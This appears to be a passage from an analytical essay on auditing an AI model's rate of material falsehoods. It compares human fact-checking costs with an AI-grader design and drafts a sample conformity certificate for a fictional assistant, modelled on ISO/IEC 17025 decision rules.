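The audit needs 1,400 human checks, 400 flagged responses and 1,000 passed ones. Published checking speeds differ by a factor of more than 100.

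Niwa and colleagues give the most useful figures. Their three professional checkers took an average of three minutes per claim, and each check cost $2.50. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so one person would take about 34 minutes per response, close to the half hour assumed in the earlier estimates. The checkers received up to ten web pages of evidence for each claim, so an audit in which they had to find the evidence themselves could easily take longer.

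The checkers in *MUCH* (2025) labelled about 350 claims an hour, or roughly ten seconds per claim, which is hardly enough time to look anything up. By contrast, *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports that one person needed more than four hours to check a document of about 400 words, mostly because they had to search for evidence.

The table applies each checking speed to the audit and to a plain random sample checked by hand. The calculations use one checker per response, 11.3 claims per response where speed is measured per claim, and $50 an hour, the rate implied by Niwa and colleagues' total of $14,632 for 294 hours.

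| Speed taken from | Time per response | Audit with grader (1,400 checks) | Plain random sample (1,225 checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUCH* | 2 minutes | 45 hours, $2,300 | 40 hours, $2,000 |
| Niwa and colleagues | 34 minutes | 790 hours, $40,000 | 690 hours, $35,000 |
| *Factcheck-Bench* | 4 hours | 5,600 hours, $280,000 | 4,900 hours, $245,000 |

Pay also varies. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) reports paying trained freelancers about $30 an hour, a rate that would cut these costs by two fifths. Niwa and colleagues used three checkers for every claim. Using three for every response would triple these costs, to about $119,000 at their speed.

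Running the grader costs much less. Zhao and colleagues reported that graders with web search cost $0.07 to $0.49 per response, so labelling 20,000 responses would cost $1,400 to $9,800.

The last column of the table is based on 1,225 checks because a plain random sample of that size with 5 material falsehoods, or 0.41%, also has an upper bound of 0.86%. The audit therefore took 175 more human checks with the grader than it would have without it. If the true rate is 0.44% and the grader catches 90% of falsehoods, checking 1,400 random responses by hand would give the assistant a 71% chance of passing, compared with 64% with the grader.

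The two-phase plan needs about 1,000 checks just to put an upper limit on how many falsehoods the grader missed, and checking the 320 false alarms then uses up the savings in checks. The plan would have broken even if the grader had raised fewer than about 145 false alarms, a rate of 0.7% instead of 1.6%.

Choi and colleagues reached a similar result for a different design, in which people label outputs only to measure a grader's error rates. They paired eight models so that one answered multiple-choice questions and another judged the answers. On a text benchmark, only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than direct checking, and none did on a benchmark with images. The best pair, in which GPT-5.5 judged a much weaker Llama model, saved about 30% of the labels. These figures leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label, so the real savings would be smaller.

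I would still consider using the grader because it led the checkers to 80 confirmed falsehoods, which the developer can study and correct. The plain sample would have found about five. If the only purpose is to decide whether to issue the certificate, the plain sample is simpler and cheaper.

### The certificate these data support

Testing laboratories already have rules for stating that a product meets a limit. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, describes the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 as the basis for accrediting laboratories. The standard requires a *decision rule*, which sets out how the laboratory allows for measurement uncertainty when it declares a pass or a fail. The laboratory normally has to agree the rule with the customer, according to the text quoted by IECEx, a certification scheme for equipment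 used in explosive atmospheres.

According to *7.8.6 Reporting Statements of Conformity*, an online guide to the standard, the final statement must identify the results it applies to, the specification the product meets or fails, and the decision rule. The laboratory must also consider the risks of false acceptance and false rejection when it documents the rule.

A falsehood certificate can follow the same pattern. It should give the upper bound as well as the limit, and it shouldn't advertise the assistant as "99.6% truthful", because that figure assumes that the grader missed nothing. For the fictional assistant, it might read:

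At 95% confidence, at most 1% of the text responses that Assistant X (version 4.2, web search on, default reasoning effort) gave between 1 and 30 September 2026 to consumers who share their data contained a material falsehood. An AI grader flagged 400 of 20,000 randomly drawn responses, and people confirmed a material falsehood in 80 of them. People also checked a random 1,000 of the 19,600 responses that the grader passed and found none. Before drawing the sample, the auditor registered a rule that the assistant would fail unless the upper bound was below 1%. The rule divided the 5% risk of false certification equally between flagged and passed responses and counted unresolved responses as false, though there were none. The upper bound was 0.86%, so the assistant passed on the first attempt. The 0.86% figure assumes that the checkers recognised every material falsehood they saw. The upper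 bound rises to 0.95% if they missed 10%, and above 1% if they missed 15%. The certification does not cover business users, consumers who do not share their data, conversations with images or files, other configurations, or misleading omissions, and it gives no separate assurance for health questions or any other single topic. It expires on 31 December 2026, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the search tool or the default reasoning effort.
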